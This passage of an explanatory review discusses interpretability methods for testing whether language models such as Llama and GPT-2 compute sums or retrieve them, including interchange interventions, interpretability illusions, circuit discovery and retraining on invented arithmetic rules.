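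Researchers can limit how much the mapping does by itself by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a complex mapping was almost perfect throughout training, while the success of linear mappings roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Testing on new material also helps, because the complex mappings mostly failed on names that had not appeared in their training examples. Researchers could do the same test with withheld sums if they also kept those sums out of the search for directions. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would show how much the mapping can do by itself.

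These precautions could make the search miss a carry, because nobody knows whether a model stores a carry in a form that a linear mapping can find. Numbers on dials are already more complicated than positions on a line. If a linear search fails, the carry may be absent or may have a more complicated form, but the results of a more flexible search would be harder to trust.

Even when an algorithm is a sound match for a network, other algorithms may match it too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers could propose many algorithms for a single network but usually test only a few. For addition, they should at least compare computing a carry with estimating the sum's rough size, since either could explain how the model gets the tens digit right.

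### Pathways that ordinary sums don't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even a simple linear swap can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose that two coordinates of an activation are relevant to the carry:

- The first is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and −1 if they don't, but no later part of the model uses it.
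- The second is 0 for every ordinary sum, but the model's answer would drop by ten if it were 1.

The activation is then (1, 0) for 36+59 and (−1, 0) for 21+32. If the search picks the diagonal direction v = (1, −1)/√2, the swap gives:

new activation = (1, 0) + v × (−1/√2 − 1/√2) = (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both sums. The model answers 85, as if it used a carry, but it would never do this without the intervention. It could even have looked up 95.

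To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, and swap only the first part. In this example, that part is the second coordinate, which is 0 in both sums, so the swap would have no effect. They found misleading directions of this kind in the MLP layers of GPT-2, but they don't reject the method as a whole, because they also found a direction outside those layers that held up under further experiments.

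Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also flags correct directions as misleading. They demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, where the correct direction is undisputed. Swapping only the part of that direction that affects the output keeps just 20% of the effect, so the direction fails the check. They also note that in the disputed MLP layers, the swaps produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 was right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the scores shifted, which can be large even when the answer stays the same.

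Both points are reasons to count only exact new answers. Wu and colleagues also recommend learning directions from many examples and testing them on separate ones. A direction learned from a single pair may only return the source prompt's answer.

These precautions may not be enough for addition. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where searches limited to rotations had failed. They allowed a slightly more flexible mapping, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. If the base is 27+64=91 and the source is 18+11=29, which has no carry, swapping in the source's carry value should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the new mapping, such swaps had a strong effect on new pairs too.

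The researchers then examined the two coordinates at layer 20. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed by ten along a second direction, at right angles to the first. The mapping had connected the two directions. With both coordinates removed, Llama still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so its addition hardly depends on them. The researchers could also use the same difference between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

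The proposed experiment should therefore include two more checks. The first is to remove the directions for the carry, which should cause errors on sums with a carry. The second is to try to train a swap that makes the carry change the answer by, say, 7 instead of 10. If this swap works as well as the original, the original's success is only weak evidence of how the model adds. The removal check can be inconclusive too, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing one. Sutter and colleagues also note that a misleading swap doesn't prove that the model has no carry, since it could store one in a nonlinear form.

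### The choice of prompts

A circuit or learned direction describes how a model handles the prompts used to find it, but the model may not handle all of those prompts in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box, then looked for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that covers both tasks. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

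| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks like a single good explanation of both tasks, although each separate circuit works poorly on the other's task. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections come from one or both of the separate circuits. The same kind of mixture could arise if a model retrieves some sums in a set and computes others.

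Rai and colleagues also compared different versions of the same task. Of 136 comparisons across four tasks and three models, the circuits worked in both directions in only 43, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. The circuits did better on addition, working in both directions in three of five comparisons and in one direction in the other two, but all five were on a single model.

One suggested method is to sort prompts by which connections matter for each prompt before looking for a circuit. In the proposed experiment, researchers could sort the sums this way and see whether the groups match how often each sum occurred in training. They should also search for directions separately in sums with and without a carry, then test each set of directions on the other group.

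### Retrieval and computation as a matter of degree

A more basic objection is that the three accounts may be points on a scale. A fact about 6 and 9 is a table entry that serves many sums, and a rule can be seen as an entry that serves all of them. For the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, we can count how many would share each stored part:

| Stored part | Sums that share it |
|---|---|
| The answer to 36+59, in either order | 2 |
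| 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 | 200 |
| Remainders of 1 and 4 after division by 5 give a multiple of 5 | 800 |
| An even number plus an odd number is odd | 5,000 |
| One rule for adding any two numbers | 10,000 |

This objection seems right, but it makes the question easier to measure. Researchers can remove one part of a model, such as a group of neurons, and count the sums for which the model's score for the right answer drops sharply. A part that affects two sums is close to a table entry, while one that affects thousands is closer to a piece of a rule. The experiments that withhold or repeat sums during training measure the same thing by showing how far the effect of one sum spreads to others.

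A model can use the same parts for thousands of sums and still get others wrong. Researchers should therefore report both how many sums use each part and the fraction of all number pairs for which those parts give the right answer.

For one-digit sums, there is almost no distinction between computation and retrieval. 6+9=15 is a whole sum, but it also contains the digit fact that a model needs to add the ones digits in 36+59.

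### When the training data is secret

Outsiders can't keep 36+59 out of a commercial model's training text, and they usually can't find out how often it occurred there. They can still test the model on sums of long random numbers, which almost certainly did not appear in that text. If a model's weights are public, as with Llama 3, researchers can also swap partial results inside the model while it adds such numbers. But evidence that a model computes long sums would not show how it answers 36+59, because it may well have memorized that answer.

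If the weights are private too, researchers can study only the model's answers. Patterns of mistakes can still be evidence against retrieval of whole sums, as they were for the shifted operands in GPT-5, but they rarely show whether the model retrieves partial facts or follows a procedure with an unreliable step.

Another option is to teach a model answers that nobody would have written. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this with small open models, using the 81 additions from 1+1 to 9+9. The model first trains on the correct sums. One copy then trains on a fixed false answer to each addition, which it can only memorize. Other copies train on 57 of the additions with answers that follow an invented rule, and the software tests them on the remaining 24.

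| Invented rule | 5+3 | 3+5 | Comparison without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to the sum | 11 | 11 | Add a random number from 1 to 3 |
| Add 18 to the sum | 26 | 26 | Add a random number from 1 to 18 |
| Add 18, or only 9 if the first number is smaller | 26 | 17 | The same answers, shuffled |

A model should do much better than its comparison model on the 24 withheld additions if it has learned the rule, but no better if it has only memorized facts. The results will be imprecise with so few additions, since even a perfect score would give a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 100%. The manual describes the method and, by design, reports no findings.

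A weakness of the design is that, under the two simpler rules, a model could answer 5+3 by looking up 3+5. The software picks the withheld additions at random without keeping reversed pairs together, so about 70% of those with two different numbers will have their reversed form in training. The comparison models don't correct for this, because they usually get different answers for the two orders. The third rule avoids the problem because reversing the numbers changes the answer.

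Learning a rule also doesn't show how the model found the original sum. The model could look up 5+3=8 and then add 18, and Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler rules rely on arithmetic the model already has. Retraining the model with false answers on 57 correct sums leaves a similar ambiguity. If it also recovers the other 24, it may have relearned how to add, or it might just be recalling those answers from earlier training.

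Two-digit sums would bring the method closer to the question about 36+59. Researchers could teach a model that 36+59=97 and then ask for 46+19. If the answer changes from 65 to 67, the false sum has probably altered a fact about 6 and 9 that both sums use. If only the answer to 36+59 changes, the result is ambiguous, because a model that computes its sums can also learn a single exception, as Du and colleagues' small model did.
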